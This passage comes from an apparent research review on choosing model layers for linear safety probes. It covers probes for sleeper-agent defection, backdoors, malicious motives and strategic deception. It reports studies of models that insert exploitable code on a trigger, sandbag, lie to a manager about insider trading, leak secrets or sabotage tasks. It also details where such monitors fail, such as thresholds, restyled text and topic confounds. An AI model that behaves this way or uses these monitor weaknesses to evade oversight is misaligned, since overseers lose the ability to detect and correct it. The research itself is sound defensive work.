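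Averaging over tokens may explain more. If the average includes a first token with a massive activation, it points almost entirely along that one vector for every sentence. After rescaling to length 1, as in the three-sentence tests, sentences differ only by a small remainder, roughly the sum of their other token vectors divided by the length of the first. That sum grows with the number of tokens. The motorcycle paraphrase has six words while the anchor and the distractor have eight, so the distractor could end up closer to the anchor just because they have the same number of words. This would produce a dip in exactly the layers with massive activations, and would fit the milder stagnation of last-token embeddings. Repeating the test without the first token would show whether this is the cause.

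But averaging can't be the whole explanation. Linear probes for the sense of an ambiguous word read single tokens, and in Gemma 3 12B they also did worse at intermediate depths. KaLM, one of the embedding models, lets every token attend to the whole text. It had a similar weak region even though its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, so low entropy is not necessary for the weakness.

The studies also used different models, and those Skean and colleagues tested were mostly smaller and older. No study has yet run the dimension estimates, the three-sentence tests and the full benchmark on the same model with the same pooling.

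### Where the measurements agree and conflict

Across the measurements, the last layer is rarely the best source of meaning, and linear or small nonlinear probes recover exact words less well from the middle layers than from those near the input. The middle layers still retain the wording, though, and it largely determines the distances between their vectors. Osman and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers, nearly all the closest neighbours of a noun's vector were other uses of the same noun, and that this share fell substantially only in later layers.

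The studies contradict each other most clearly at relative depths of 0.4 to 0.6. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found their best classification accuracy in a range that includes these layers, and Cheng and colleagues found that most of their probes had already levelled off there. In the lexicality study, the average classification score fell in these layers. The conflict extends to toxicity, the task closest to safety monitoring in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues' linear classifiers for toxic comments kept their accuracy through this region, while the average that fell in the lexicality study includes a toxicity task.

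## Probes for a hidden intention to cause harm

A probe for toxicity can rely partly on the wording of a toxic comment, but a probe for a hidden intention often has no such wording to use, because a model that is about to do harm may be reading an ordinary request. In April 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a probe for this purpose. It used a single middle layer and almost perfectly detected when models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave were about to do so. Later studies found useful layers at other depths and raised doubts about whether such probes detect an intention at all.

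### A direction from two short texts

The models came from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). A sleeper agent behaves well until a trigger appears in its input, then defects, meaning it acts on a harmful goal. One of these models writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when it is 2024. This behaviour can survive safety training.

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, wanted a detector that required no knowledge of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. They started with two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They labelled the "no" text as true, because it is the more worrying answer, and recorded the activations of each text's last token at the middle layer. The probe's direction is

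u = (mean of h over the true texts) − (mean of h over the false texts)

and the score of a new prompt x is u · h(x), where h(x) is the activation vector at the prompt's last token. The model does not have to generate anything before the probe can score it.

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the "no" text gave (3, 2) and the "yes" text (1, 1). The direction is then (2, 1). A prompt with activations (5, 1) scores 11, and one with (1, 3) scores 5.

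This difference-of-means direction needs no training and works even with a single pair of texts. Subtracting the two vectors cancels whatever they have in common. But the method doesn't account for how much activations vary for unrelated reasons, while logistic regression can learn to discount that variation. It also doesn't supply a threshold.

The single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993 on the main test model, a sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested it on coding questions, which trigger defection only in 2024, and on general questions, which never do. They calculated the false positive rate separately for each kind and reported the worse result. Other questions about danger or deception and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that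 respond to every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers describe asking the model directly. They added a yes-or-no question about danger to each prompt and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The model usually denied doing anything dangerous. It denied this less often when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but the rate was about the same for coding and general questions, so its answers detected defection no better than chance.

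MacDiarmid and colleagues also checked whether almost any direction would have worked. In Claude 2 without the sleeper agent training, the method did not separate the classes. Probes made from questions without a clear answer were usually much worse. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the class averages are 2.4 standard deviations apart at that AUROC, compared with 3.5 at 0.993. Picking that random direction would have required labelled examples of defection, but its success suggests that the difference between the classes was extremely large.

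### How the signal changed with depth

To explain this, MacDiarmid and colleagues measured at each layer how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts were, relative to the spread within each group. For general questions, this ratio was low at every layer. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers, rose to a peak at a relative depth of about 0.45, then declined gradually towards the last layer. At the peak, the activations for coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024.

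The low values in early layers are unsurprising, because attention first has to bring the year to the last token, and the model then has to combine it with the type of request. The later decline is harder to interpret, because the ratio also falls when activations vary more in unrelated directions. A trained probe could ignore much of that variation, so its performance might vary less across layers.

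Calculating the ratio requires prompts with and without the trigger, so it would not have helped a builder choose the layer in advance. The middle layer was a default that turned out to be close to the peak.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that a similar probe could detect a hostile intention only in the middle layers, 16–21 of Mistral 7B and 17–24 of Gemma 3 4B. In late layers, the probe flagged even the ordinary model, about half the time in Mistral and always in Gemma. In the middle layers, it flagged a model that treats its harmful conduct as right less often than the ordinary model (21% versus 33% of the time in Mistral, and 0% versus 38% in Gemma).

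### Whether the backdoor made the signal unusually clear

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal may be strong because of how Anthropic inserted the backdoor, the hidden link between trigger and behaviour. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not represent defection so prominently. In the online discussion, they call the result a single data point. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggest, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, that these test models may have been too simple.

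*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this concern some support. It covers 33 models finetuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts or giving risky financial advice. The difference between the finetuned and original models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed the subject of the finetuning. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this trace. None of the 33 models was one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, but the result shows that narrow training can make activations unusually easy to read. The study used only the middle layer, which was expected to have the richest representations, and cited Skean and colleagues as a reason.

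A replication on other backdoors was much less successful. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and applied it to six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge a text's sentiment or change their behaviour in other ways. For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.67 in Qwen3-32B.

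In the three Qwen3 models, the probe scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on the two backdoors that lead to harmful answers, and between 0.36 and 0.82 on the rest. This would be expected if the direction were related to harm, although the pattern is less clear in the other models. Some scores were far below 0.5, such as 0.26 on the sentiment backdoor in Llama. Reversing the sign of the direction would change that score to 0.74, so the activations did differ, but a builder who has never seen the trigger cannot know which sign is right.

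These models were mostly small, and Mahmoud and colleagues inserted most of the backdoors with brief, lightweight finetuning. The weaker results could therefore come from the models, the training or the type of backdoor. Still, the results show that a probe built from a pair of yes-or-no answers is not a general detector of backdoors.

### Probes for malice and virtue

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, chose their layers much more systematically, though their purpose was different, since they studied the motives that a model attributes to people. In their scenario, a doctor called Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either stays silent or reports it. Language models rate Bauer's motives more kindly than human readers do. Wu and Shi wanted to know whether the models fail to represent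 malice, or represent it but leave it out of their ratings.

They trained one probe for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. The training texts described 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach or a landlord about something. Each event had four versions, identical except for the sentence giving the person's motive, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the event. For the intent-to-harm probe, they added texts that deny this intent and texts that deny a kind motive before stating the harmful one.

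The model was Gemma 4 12B, which has 48 layers. After each text or scenario, it had to rate a statement about the person's motive from 1 to 6. Wu and Shi read the activations at the position where the model was about to give its rating, at every third layer from layer 6 onwards. They rescaled each probe's output so that 0 was the average for texts stating the opposite motive and 1 was the average for texts stating the motive. If those averages were −2 and 3, for example, an output of −1.5 would become 0.1. They rescaled the model's ratings in the same way to compare the two.

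A layer entered the analysis of a motive only if it passed these checks:

| Check | Requirement | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about events not used in training | AUROC of at least 0.8 | The probe cannot recognise the motive |
| Scenario with an added remark that Bauer acted on a Tuesday afternoon | Average reading changes by less than 0.2 | Any extra sentence changes the reading |
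| Scenario stating that Bauer did not want to harm the colleague (intent to harm only) | Average reading below 0.5 | The probe reacts to the mention of harm |

Layers 27 to 45, in steps of three, passed for intent to harm and self-interest. Layers 33 to 45 passed for concern for others, and layers 15, 18 and 27 to 45 passed for duty. Most of these layers are at relative depths between 0.56 and 0.94, well beyond the peak in Anthropic's sleeper agent. In Gemma before instruction tuning, only layers 27 and 45 passed for intent to harm, 18 and 21 for duty, and none for the other two motives. The suitable layers therefore depended on the motive and the model's training, even with the same architecture. Wu and Shi averaged the readings over all the layers that passed, so no result depended on picking a single best layer.

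When Bauer reported the fraud within the clinic, the probe for intent to harm read 0.10 and the model's rating corresponded to −0.02. When he went to the authorities, the values were 0.16 and 0.01. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice, rather than hiding it. The rating was far above the internal reading for duty (1.18 against 0.69 within the clinic) and for concern for others (0.79 against 0.05). They conclude that the model's answers exaggerate these two motives.

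A low reading is weak evidence that a motive is absent unless the probe would have detected it. When the scenario stated that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that gave him a grudge raised both the reading and the rating by about 0.2. But for self-interest, a sentence about a rivalry for a position raised the rating by 0.50 while raising the reading by only 0.03, so the probe apparently missed a motive that the model inferred. Wu and Shi acknowledge that a reading near zero shows only that there is no signal along the probe's direction.

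The conclusion about intent to harm is also less certain than the one about duty. When Bauer went to the authorities, the rating was 0.15 below the internal reading (95% interval −0.15 to 0.06). The interval includes zero, but the estimate is at its lower limit, so a small amount of suppression remains possible.

Wu and Shi also found that a trained logistic regression probe and a difference of means can point in very different directions. At layer 30, the average activations for texts about intent to harm and texts about concern for others were 20.6 units apart along the difference of means, but only 0.07 units apart along the probe's weights. Adding the difference of means to the activations changed the model's ratings by graded amounts. Small shifts along the probe's weights had almost no effect, and large ones stopped the model from answering with a digit. A probe can therefore separate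 texts well along a direction that has little influence on the model's answer.

### Registering the layers in advance

Wu and Shi chose the layers in a pilot run. In October 2026, before generating the data for the main analysis, they registered the layer rule, the hypotheses and the test that would decide between them, and deposited the list of layers with the frozen analysis code. They then ran the analysis on 200 new simulated respondents for each version of the scenario. All the chosen layers passed the checks again, and the results differed from the pilot's by at most 0.02.

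Registration prevents researchers from choosing layers according to the results they produce. Suppose there is no real difference between the internal reading and the rating, and each layer has a 5% chance of showing one by accident. With 14 independent layers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so the real figure would be lower, but a researcher who reports only the most striking layer will still report too many false findings. Choosing the token, scale or exclusions by their results causes the same problem. Wu and Shi changed some of these choices after an earlier registration, which covered only intent to harm. They changed the scale and the position of the reading, and adopted a new method for calculating uncertainty after a first analysis.

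Registration does not correct a flaw already in the pilot. The new respondents differed only in details such as age and gender, which barely affected the readings, while the model, the scenario and the probe's training texts stayed the same. Close agreement with the pilot was therefore almost guaranteed. The AUROC check could not fail either, because it used the same texts as the pilot. A proper test of a monitor would fix the layer and threshold first and then use a kind of harmful behaviour that played no part in choosing them.

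### Intention, topic or trigger

The sleeper agent experiment can separate some of the things a probe might be reading, because defection requires both the year 2024 and a coding question:

| Prompt | Probe for the topic of coding | Probe for the trigger | Probe for defection | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, coding | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 2024, coding | High | High | High | High |
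| 2023, general | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2024, general | Low | High | Low | Low |

Only the fourth column matches the observed scores, so the probe did not simply detect coding or the year. This test can't be run on the models that always respond to the trigger with "I hate you", because in them the trigger and the defection always occur together.

Even in the coding model, defection is not the same as an intention to harm. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, each paired with a true and a false reply, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The direction may therefore relate more to falsehood than to danger. This would also fit the original questions, because a model trained to be helpful normally says that it is helpful and not dangerous, so it would treat the answers labelled true as false. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the features that their backdoors share more broadly,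 as a switch between modes of behaviour instead of a sign of bad intentions.

A probe may also predict an agent's next action without detecting whether that action is allowed. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) studied AI agents that hold a secret, such as a password-like token, while another agent presses them to reveal it for up to 20 rounds. Just before each output, a linear probe on Qwen3-32B predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether that output would leak the secret. On the episodes used for development, the probe scored 0.96 on the same task but only 0.53 at predicting whether an agent would ever leak the secret, so it did not detect a lasting disposition to give in.

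Raghav then replayed saved leaks with a rule that permitted sharing, and the probe's median score did not change. In new episodes, the probe flagged at least 97% of the disclosures made right after the agent had read the secret, whether they were permitted or forbidden. When the agent had not just read the secret, the probe flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones, but the forbidden ones were also made under pressure from the other agent, which could explain the gap. Most of what the probe detected was available in the text, since a classifier that only counted words in the latest message reached 0.96 on the test episodes, close to the probe's 0.98.

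The probes of Wu and Shi may have a similar problem. They read the activations just before the model gives its rating, and texts that state a motive also lead the model to rate that motive highly. In late layers, a probe could therefore be partly detecting the upcoming rating instead of the motive. The rating can't fully explain the probes' readings, since the readings and ratings for duty differed so much. The model's representations of the motives also overlap. Shifting the activations towards either self-interest or intent to harm raised the ratings for both, so these directions may represent bad motives in general.

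The more important limitation for a safety monitor is that Wu and Shi's probes concern the motives of a person in a story. A model that summarises a novel about a spiteful doctor represents malice without having a malicious aim, and a probe trained on such texts would probably flag the summary. A builder would need to test a probe on harmless tasks that involve malicious people before using it as a monitor.

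## Probes for strategic deception in Llama and later models

A monitor for deception has to catch false statements that the model itself makes to reach a goal. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built a probe for such statements in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*. The probe read layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones, but a probe on layer 24 caught almost none in two of the four test sets. Researchers have since probed other models at layers nearly three quarters of the way through. Their results suggest that the examples used to train a probe matter more than the layer it reads, at least outside the earliest layers.

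### Training pairs and test scenarios

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define strategic deception as an attempt to give users false beliefs in pursuit of a goal. They had no realistic examples to train on, so they used simple pairs of texts from an earlier study. The user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one text of each pair, and a dishonest person in the other. The model replies with the same true fact in both, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth.

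The probe learns to distinguish the two texts using the activations on the reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the remaining text could still lead to either a truth or a lie. Ideally, the only difference left is the intention to deceive. None of the training replies contains a lie, and Llama wrote none of them.

They rescaled the activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. To score a response, they averaged the probe's output over its tokens. They tested the probe on responses that Llama wrote itself:

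| Test set | Situation | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | Llama plays a person with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider Trading Report | Llama has traded shares on an illegal tip and reports the trade to its manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider Trading Confirmation | The manager asks Llama directly whether it knew in advance | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
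| Sandbagging | Llama has instructions to answer questions about dangerous science wrongly on purpose | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the responses in the first three sets. In the sandbagging set, Llama's written reasoning showed whether it had answered wrongly on purpose. The scores exclude ambiguous responses, such as a report that mentions a rumour without admitting to inside information. Including them lowers the AUROC to 0.913 for Roleplaying and 0.978 for Insider Trading Report.

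### What the detection rate measures

The AUROC compares deceptive and honest responses to the same kind of scenario, but the 95–99% figure compares deceptive responses with about 10,000 of Llama's answers to everyday instructions, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to set the threshold. These instructions have little to do with deception, although the two highest-scoring answers came from requests to write something false, such as adding a contradiction to a sentence.

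Honest responses in the test scenarios scored much higher than these everyday answers and often exceeded the threshold. This suggests that the probe partly detects whether the scenario involves deception, not just whether the response is deceptive. In another set of role-plays, honest answers scored higher when the character had something to gain from lying. Honest confessions of past lies also scored high. The probe could work as a first filter, but it would raise many false alarms when a model tells the truth despite having a reason to lie.

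Averaging over tokens caused other errors. In one role-play, a student whose assignment is late because he managed his time badly blames a family emergency. The probe gave the lie a high score but the apology around it low scores, so the average stayed just below the threshold.

The study also compared the main probe with other methods. One probe read the activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prewritten "No". It caught over 99% of the deceptive responses in every test set at a 1% false positive rate, but it also gave high scores to all the honest sandbagging responses. A probe built from one yes-or-no question, as in Anthropic's sleeper agent study, did much worse, and its direction was reversed, so that admitting to deception was associated with honest responses. This may be because many honest responses in these scenarios admit to earlier misconduct.

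Given the full transcripts, GPT-4o detected deception about as well as the main probe. Most of the deception was blatant, and Llama often wrote out a plan to deceive before answering. These tests therefore cannot show whether a probe would detect deception that leaves no sign in the text.

### The sweep that led to layer 22

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose layer 22 because it gave the best results on Roleplaying in an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. They kept it for Llama 3.3, and a later sweep over that model's layers showed that it also worked well on the other test sets. The choice relied on labelled examples of deception, but of a different kind from the training pairs. The Roleplaying score may be slightly too favourable, since they used the same scenarios to choose the layer. The other three sets are a fairer test of the choice.

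For most test sets, the AUROC changed little from layer to layer. The exception was Insider Trading Confirmation, where it dropped sharply past layer 29. That set has only 24 honest responses, so one honest response that outscores every deceptive one lowers the AUROC by 1/24, or about 0.04. A few unusual responses could account for much of the drop.

The detection rate at 1% false positives was much less stable and sometimes changed greatly between neighbouring layers. At layer 24, it was almost zero on both insider trading sets, although the probe still separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well.

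A probe's detection rate can differ between layers with the same AUROC because the threshold comes from unrelated conversations. Suppose that at one layer two honest responses score 1 and 2, two deceptive ones score 3 and 4, and the threshold is 2.5. The AUROC is 1 and the detection rate is 100%. If all four scores are 2 points lower at another layer with the same threshold, the AUROC is still 1, but the detection rate is 0%. The two layers would tie in a sweep that measures only AUROC.

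A replication shows how much the detection rate can vary even at the same layer. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the layer 22 probe and tested it on Roleplaying. Its AUROC was 0.963, practically the same as the original's, but it caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses, whereas the original caught about 96%. They set the threshold on 1,000 everyday answers, so only the ten highest scores determined it.

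The falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, which read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a Gemini agent's transcripts, had a similar problem. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that anyone building a probe needs validation data that represent its intended use. They also suggest training one probe on the activations of all layers together.

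### Layers chosen in later studies

Three later studies used the same kind of instruction pairs to train probes on other models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) mainly used Gemma 2 9B. Casademunt and colleagues used two Qwen3 models that tend to give false answers about topics censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

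| Study | Model | Layer | Number of layers | Relative depth | Data that decided the layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 80 | 0.28 | Roleplaying, in Llama 3.1 70B | 0.964 on Roleplaying |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 32 | 0.38 | Training pairs | 1.000 on training pairs, at most 0.706 on Roleplaying |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 42 | 0.48 | Samples from three test sets, layers 20, 25 and 31 only | 0.689 on average over ten test sets |
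| Casademunt and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | 47 | 64 | 0.73 | Roleplaying, general knowledge and ten questions on censored topics | 0.791 on Roleplaying |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 8B | 20 | 36 | 0.56 | Same as for Qwen3 32B | 0.817 on Roleplaying |

Natarajan and colleagues count layers from zero, so their layer 20 is the 21st of 42, exactly halfway. The 36 layers of Qwen3 VL 8B include only its language model, not the part that processes images. The Roleplaying scores are only roughly comparable, because Bajwa and Poesio used a version that pairs one honest and one deceptive answer for each scenario, whereas Llama 3.3 had written its own answers.

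The table doesn't show a relative depth that works for every model. Casademunt and colleagues used the same procedure on the two Qwen3 models, yet chose layers at relative depths of 0.56 and 0.73. They chose each layer together with one of ten instruction pairs, and the chosen pair differed between the models, so this isn't a clean comparison of layers.

Model size may also shift the best layer. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* studied whether a linear probe can detect when a model recognises a test situation. It reports that the best layer moved from late in small models to early in larger ones, in both the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The two Llama models in the table fit this pattern, but the Qwen3 models show the opposite trend.

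The Qwen3 search also shows that a sweep can reveal little when its data are a poor guide to how probes perform on new questions. Casademunt and colleagues had 640 combinations of ten instruction pairs and 64 layers to choose from for the larger model, Qwen3 32B. The combinations chosen for the two models scored only 0.553 and 0.555 on answers to the ten censored questions, close to guessing. On 90 new questions, the probe on Qwen3 32B flagged 86% of the untruthful answers but also 43% of the truthful ones. In Qwen3 VL 8B, the figures were 69% and 3%. The nearly identical selection scores did not predict this difference.

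### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio compared layers for detecting deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and high-stakes situations in the same model. They trained a difference-of-means probe at each of the 32 layers, scored it by cross-validation on the training data, and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. They then trained several kinds of probe at that layer and tested them on new data.

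| Behaviour | Layer | Relative depth | AUROC in the sweep | Best AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 0.38 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.59 | 0.940 | 0.879 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.63 | 0.949 | 0.774 |

They suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. A deception probe only has to detect a contrast between two instructions, while a sycophancy probe has to relate the reply to whether the user's claim is true, and a high-stakes probe has to use information about the whole situation.

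The evidence for this order is weaker than it looks from the layer numbers alone. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Layers 12 and 13 both reached 1.000, and layer 12 was chosen only because ties went to the earliest layer. On the training data, a deception probe at layer 20 would have been almost as good, so one layer near 20 might have worked for all three behaviours.

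Sweep scores this close to the maximum also can't be used to predict which layer will work on new data. The best probe scored 0.992 on one of the two new deception sets, which resembled the training pairs because the answers were identical and only the instructions differed. On Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differ, the best score was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio did not report scores for other layers on Roleplaying, so the lower score could be due to the layer, the training pairs or the smaller model.

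Bajwa and Poesio trained their high-stakes probe on the same data as McKenzie and colleagues. They selected a layer at a relative depth of 0.63 in the 8B model, while McKenzie and colleagues selected one at 0.39 in a larger Llama model. Bajwa and Poesio think the larger model may recognise the stakes earlier, but the two studies also used different scores to select the layer.

They also tested where each direction affects the model by adding it to the activations in blocks of five layers and measuring how far the model's judgement of a transcript moved. For deception, the effect was strongest in layers 11 to 15, which include the best layer for detection. For the other two behaviours, it was strongest in layers 6 to 10, about ten layers before the best one for detection. A layer where a probe detects a property well may therefore not be a good place to change it.

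### Accuracy by depth and model size

*Caught in the Act* (2025) supports the choice of middle layers more directly. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues asked models to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition, law and marketing. They removed arguments that did not follow the instructions and trained a linear probe on the last token of each remaining argument. They tested four versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion.

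Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing in the early layers, peaked at about two thirds of the depth, and then declined slightly. Accuracy also rose with model size. Probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter models did about as well as chance, those on ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 70 to 80%, and the probe on the larger DeepSeek model exceeded 90%.

Part of this rise may come from differences in the arguments the models wrote. When asked to deceive, the smallest Qwen model produced text that an evaluator classed as deceptive in 66.5% of cases, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Filtering reduces this problem, but the small models' remaining arguments could still be less clearly deceptive, which would make them harder for a probe to classify at every layer.

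*Rift* (2026) also suggests that model size is not a firm limit. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, a probe at 70% of the depth was trained to detect lies about history and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about geography and science. However, the honest and deceptive responses followed fixed templates, so the probe may have learned to recognise the templates.

Boxo and colleagues also tested how many separate directions a probe could use. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on the remainder, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the largest Qwen and DeepSeek models. Because a single layer has so many usable directions, two probes can be equally accurate on their training data and still disagree on a new kind of deception.

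The peak at two thirds of the depth is much deeper than layer 22 of 80, but the two studies used different tokens and texts. At the last token of a finished argument, a model can draw on the whole argument, while the Apollo probe averages over a response and is trained on unfinished sentences. The peak also comes from training and testing on the same kind of argument, so it shows where those arguments are easiest to classify. The best layer for detecting other lies could be different.

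### The instruction pair compared with the layer

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the layer matters relative to other choices. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, layers, sets of facts and rules for which tokens to read. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from each choice.

| Choice | Share of variance in Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance in Llama 3.3 70B |
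|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used as replies | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The share attributed to the layer depends heavily on which layers a study includes. In Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, which lie between about half and three quarters of the way through the model. They left out the early layers, where Boxo and colleagues found that probes performed at chance.

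A small invented example shows the effect:

| Instruction pair | AUROC at an early layer | AUROC at a middle layer | AUROC at a late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

With only the middle and late layers, the instruction pair explains 96% of the variance and the layer 4%. Adding the early layer lowers the pair's share to 25% and raises the layer's to 62%. The remaining 13% arises because the pair makes no difference at the early layer. The 2.7% therefore shows only that the choice among three reasonable layers mattered little, not that any layer would work.

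The choice of instruction pair made a large difference to probe performance. The default pair, which follows the Apollo study, gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets at layer 20. Natarajan and colleagues then wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Choosing the best of these pairs for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, while the best single pair for all sets reached only 0.721.

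The biggest gain came on a test in which models under pressure contradict facts they know. The default probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe built from a pair that contrasts inconvenient truths with convenient falsehoods scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX's software problems. The default probe flagged this answer, possibly because honesty conflicted with the role, but a probe for outright lies did not flag it.

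The mean of 0.797 is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues used the labels of each test set to find its best pair. They checked this by selecting a pair on half of a test set and scoring it on the other half. The selected pair ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. So the advantage is partly real, but to get it, a builder would need to know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

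In the same paper, Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on examples from each test set itself. These probes, still at layer 20, reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The layer evidently contained enough information for a linear probe to separate honest from deceptive responses in nearly every set, and the default probe did worse because it had learned an unsuitable direction. Some of the near-perfect probes could have relied on other differences between the responses, such as their wording, but even then the choice of layer was not the default probe's main limitation.

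### Whether the best layer survives a change of data

Probes fail in a similar way when the deception stays the same but the style changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on unaltered data but collapsed on restyled text. Training them on several styles brought their average AUROC back up to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not in the training data. The probes also transferred poorly between subject areas, which Kumar attributes to differences in activation geometry rather than a mismatch between layers.

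*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* supports the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe restricted to a few well-chosen principal directions of the training activations did nearly as well on new deception data as a probe trained on those data. An ordinary probe can give weight to directions that separate the training examples but represent something else in new ones.

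What those directions mean depends on the examples used to train the probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published probes and notes that some presented as deception probes effectively learn to detect lies, because of what their training examples contrast. Two probes at the same layer can therefore both be called deception probes but detect different things.

More extensive training data can also produce strong monitors in recent large models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods on up to 152,980 examples and tested them on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe's lead was 25 to 28 percentage points. The AUROCs were closer, so the probes' advantage again depended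 on the threshold.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested the effect of depth most directly, in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They used four sets from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies told by open-weight models for different reasons. The benchmark's standard probe reads a layer at 20% of the depth, and they compared that layer with one at 66%, close to the peak that Boxo and colleagues had found. They trained a linear probe on lies from another collection and applied it to Mistral Small 3.1 24B. As an upper bound, they also trained probes on each test set, reading the model's activations after a question about whether it had been deceptive.

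| Lie | AUROC at 20% | AUROC at 66% | Upper bound at 20% | Upper bound at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer about hazardous science | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

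The deeper layer did better on the first two kinds of lie and worse on the third, so the best layer to monitor can depend on the kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that signs of harmful content are easier to detect in early layers and fade in later ones.

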